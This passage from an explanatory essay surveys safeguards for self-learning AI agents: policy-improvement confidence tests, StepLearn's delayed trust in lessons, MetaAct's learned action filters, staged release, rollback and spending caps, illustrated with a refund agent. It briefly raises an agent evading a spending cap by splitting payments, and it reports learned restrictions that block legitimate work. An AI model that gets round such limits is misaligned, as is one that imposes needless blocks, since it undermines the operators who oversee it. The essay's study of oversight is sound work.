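The third step is difficult because a different policy produced the records. The algorithm therefore weights the result of each recorded task by

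$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

the probability of the recorded actions $a_t$ in situations $s_t$ under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. If the old policy paid instantly 10% of the time and the new one would do so 90% of the time, each recorded instant payment counts nine times. For long tasks, these weights can become enormous. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of 12 recorded steps, a single record counts 4,096 times, so the estimate may depend on a few lucky cases.

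On a standard control problem where a car must climb a hill, the most cautious version of the test needed 900 recorded attempts to approve an improvement, or 400 with a better search for candidates. A version based on resampling the data sometimes needed only 50, but its guarantee is approximate. These numbers can be close to or below 299 because the test checks whether a policy's average performance is good enough, not whether its errors are rare. With an allowed risk of 5%, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of cases on this problem and never on the other two, one of which used real advertising data.

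The guarantee weakens with repeated use. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on the risk of accepting at least one bad policy in $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$, where $\delta$ is the risk allowed per round. If $\delta$ is 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates and guarantees nothing, although the true risk may be lower. Keeping the total risk over 20 updates to 5% requires a limit of 0.25% per update, which would raise the number of error-free trials needed in the earlier calculation from 299 to 597.

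Thomas and colleagues explicitly assume that the future will resemble the past. Suppose the records show that payments of up to 200 euros succeeded, but the limit falls to 100 on the day of release. The test may approve a policy of paying 200 euros instantly because it worked under the old limit, even though it no longer does. Using only recent records makes this less likely but leaves less data for the test.

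*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the same idea to self-driving vehicles. A new driving policy replaces the current one only if the lower confidence bound on its performance is higher than the current policy's estimated performance. This rule favours the current policy when the evidence for the new one is weak. That is sensible if the roads haven't changed, but it keeps an outdated policy in use if they have.

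### StepLearn: using a lesson before trusting it

These proofs leave open what an agent should do with a lesson that it has just learned and can't yet verify. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, let it use the lesson at once but delay lasting trust. Their system, StepLearn, works as follows:

1. After an error, a visible change or two steps without progress, a small language model may propose a lesson. It states when the lesson applies, what to do and what result to expect.
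2. The agent can use the lesson from its next step until the current session ends.
3. The harness also saves a hidden copy. When the agent takes a relevant action in a later session, the harness fixes the lesson's prediction in advance and compares it with the result.
4. The agent can use the lesson permanently once at least two later sessions have supported it and at least 67% of the conclusive tests have gone its way.
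5. The harness removes lessons that repeatedly fail or seem unhelpful.

If the refund agent learns from a rejection that it should send 150 euros by bank transfer, it can help the current customer immediately. In the next session, however, the agent can't see the lesson and may repeat the mistake. Relearning the lesson doesn't count as support for it, so the lesson may take more than two further sessions to become permanent.

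Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 website tasks from WebArena-Lite and 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. The agents went through each set five times. The table shows average success rates.

| | Websites, GPT-5-mini | Household, GPT-5-mini | Websites, Qwen3.5-35B | Household, Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 46.5% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| EvoTest | 55.6% | 71.3% | 55.6% | 83.9% |
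| StepLearn | 59.9% | 84.0% | 57.8% | 88.1% |
| StepLearn without immediate use | 56.8% | 81.8% | 51.2% | 87.2% |
| StepLearn without removing unhelpful lessons | 57.0% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 84.2% |

Immediate use helped in all four settings, most clearly on websites. Removing unhelpful lessons mattered more in the household tasks. Without removal, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth, which suggests that some lessons that passed the test later did harm.

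None of these comparisons tests the agent without the delay before lasting trust, so they don't show how much that delay contributes. The website agent also retrieved examples of past successes that had not gone through the test. An operator who uses such a test as a safeguard would have to apply it to everything the agent remembers.

The standard of proof is also low. Two successes in two trials show with 95% confidence only that a lesson's error rate is below 78%. If the predicted result would occur half the time anyway, a useless lesson has a one-in-four chance of passing two tests. A lesson's predictions can also be right every time even if the lesson doesn't help. For example, one recorded lesson is to click the account link to reach the account page, and its predictions include a change in the web address. Zhao and colleagues call their thresholds heuristic and leave it to future work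 to test whether lessons cause better results.

They also leave changing streams of tasks to future work. A lesson that worked well before a rule change could be hard to remove. On websites, StepLearn is set to remove a lesson only if it has been used at least eight times and its success rate is below 25%. If that rate covers the lesson's whole history, a lesson with 100 successes would need more than 300 failures before the harness removed it.

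### MetaAct: turning failures into blocked actions

Putting a rule in an agent's prompt does not ensure that the agent will follow it. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks. Some tasks require the agent to select the thermometer before the object it will measure, and the wrong order can end the attempt immediately. Agents broke rules of this kind in 70% of episodes, whether or not the rules were in their prompt.

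MetaAct therefore turns lessons into small programs that block actions:

1. A language model compares failed and successful runs of the same type of task.
2. It chooses from six kinds of rule, such as "do A before B" or "don't repeat an action that had no effect", and fills in the details.
3. A fixed program turns the completed rule into a filter on the agent's actions.
4. The system replays old runs to see what the filter would have blocked. It must block something in at least 30% of the failed runs, but no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs and 15% of actions that had an effect in a wider set of reasonably good runs.
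5. If the filter fails this check, the model sees examples of its mistakes and tries again, for up to three rounds.

The replay needs no new trials because the system can calculate whether a filter would have blocked a recorded action. A written lesson can't be checked this way because its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

With these filters, the share of episodes with a violation fell from 70% to zero in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Scores rose by about 10 points in ScienceWorld and about 8 in WebShop. Giving the agent the same rules as text had almost no effect on violations in either environment. In another test, the agent received the exact rule after each blocked action and had two chances to correct itself. It did so in 88% of cases in WebShop but only 35% in ScienceWorld.

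The zero applies only to the rules being measured. In a separate comparison of the method's components, the full system still had a violation rate of 16.7% in ScienceWorld. It produced accepted filters for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. Most rejections happened because the filter would not have blocked anything in the failed runs.

Replaying old runs screens out many bad filters but not all. On records not used to build the filters, accepted filters caused harmful blocking in 6.5% of cases and rejected filters in 23.1%. For the most severe kind of blocking, the figures were 0.2% and 10.0%. These reductions are useful, but they depend on new runs being similar to old ones.

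The agent can also build filters while it works. With GPT-4.1-mini, it broke the rules in 13% of 100 consecutive WebShop episodes, compared with 31% without learning and 35% with written lessons. This suggests that an agent can create some of its own restrictions without a person checking each one, at least where the underlying rules stay the same.

For the refund agent, a filter might prevent a second payment of the same refund, but none of the six kinds of rule can express a limit on the amount. Suppose an operator added a kind that could, and the agent learned to block instant payments above 100 euros. If the shop later raised the limit to 200, the filter would block the test payment needed to discover the change. MetaAct can retire a poorly performing filter after four uses, but only 2 of its 23 ScienceWorld filters were used at least four times, so the results don't show whether it can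 remove an outdated one.

### Staged release, rollback and permission limits

Staged release gives a new version of the agent only part of the work at first. Wu and colleagues describe tests on a small share of traffic, such as 10%, as standard practice at internet companies. Sending 10% of refunds to the new version cuts the damage it can do by 90%, but evidence about it also arrives ten times more slowly. If ten requests come in a day, the new version gets one of them, so 299 trials take 299 days. If the rules change every 200 requests, the new version handles about 20 between changes.

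Staged release is still good at catching large defects. A version that fails half the time will almost certainly fail at least once in its first ten trials. Staged release also lets an operator compare two versions under the same conditions. If the refund limit falls while both are running, both should do worse, so a decline in only the new version is more likely to be caused by the update.

Automatic rollback needs to distinguish bad updates from changed requirements, because restoring an earlier version helps when an update has damaged the agent but not when the shop has changed its rules. If falling acceptance triggers a rollback, the harness may replace the correct new note with the old one that allows payments of up to 200 euros. Rollback also doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

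The test that triggers a rollback has to be large enough to detect the damage. For one of the methods compared with StepLearn, the researchers ran nine fixed tasks after each training update to decide whether to keep the update. They kept all 20 updates in the final run, so that run provides no evidence that the rollback was useful. With nine tasks, a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50% lowers the average number of successes by less than one, while chance alone typically changes the result by one or two.

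Permission limits don't rely on detecting a problem. A cap of 1,000 euros a day holds under both the old refund rule and the new one, as long as the bank enforces it and the agent can't change it. The cap should cover total spending so that the agent can't evade it by splitting payments. Incorrect payments within the cap will still go through, though, and a cap that is too low will block legitimate refunds on a busy day.

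Badly chosen restrictions can make an agent almost useless. In the MetaAct study, AgentSpec enforced rules that a language model wrote before the agent started, and OntoGuard enforced rules drawn from demonstrations. The table shows average scores out of 100 with DeepSeek-V4-flash, including scores on TextCraft, a crafting game.

| | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 44.3 | 80.6 | 57.6 |
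| AgentSpec | 37.4 | 29.9 | 0.0 |
| OntoGuard | 34.1 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| MetaAct | 62.1 | 97.5 | 62.1 |
| Hand-written filters | 55.3 | 76.0 | 63.6 |

The hand-written filters did well in ScienceWorld and slightly better than MetaAct in WebShop, even though they were fixed in advance. The quality of the rules therefore seems to matter more than when someone writes them, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that learning restrictions from feedback works better than fixing them in advance. The scores measure success at the task, so they are little help in judging a spending cap, which an operator may accept even if it lowers performance.

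### Less supervision, or earlier supervision?

These safeguards arguably only move human supervision to an earlier point. A person chooses the default option and acceptable loss in a conservative bandit, and the minimum performance and acceptable risk in a policy test. People also designed MetaAct's six kinds of rule and decided how many good actions a filter may block. If they chose badly, the agent will meet the wrong standard without anyone noticing. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need a designated supervisor the agent can ask for help.

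The opposing argument is that moving supervision can also greatly reduce it. Someone sets a spending cap once, and it covers thousands of payments that nobody has to inspect. MetaAct's online agent created useful filters without approval for each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that even when an agent needs a mentor, the share of trials requiring help can fall to zero under their assumptions. A person who had to approve every refund would also make mistakes, and might stop reading the requests carefully after the first few hundred.

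Which side is right depends mostly on how often the requirements change in ways that the safeguards don't cover. If the refund rules stay fixed, the work of setting up the safeguards is spread over more and more requests, and supervision per request approaches zero. If the shop keeps introducing rules that leave no trace in the interface, someone has to tell the agent about each one or update its restrictions, so supervision grows with the number of such changes, however capable the agent becomes.

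A spending cap can make those updates less urgent. If a wrong payment costs the shop no more than the amount paid, a cap of 1,000 euros a day and a weekly check limit the loss from an unnoticed rule to 7,000 euros. But if a single forbidden payment can get the shop's account closed, the cap and weekly check offer much less protection, and the person has to act before the agent pays.
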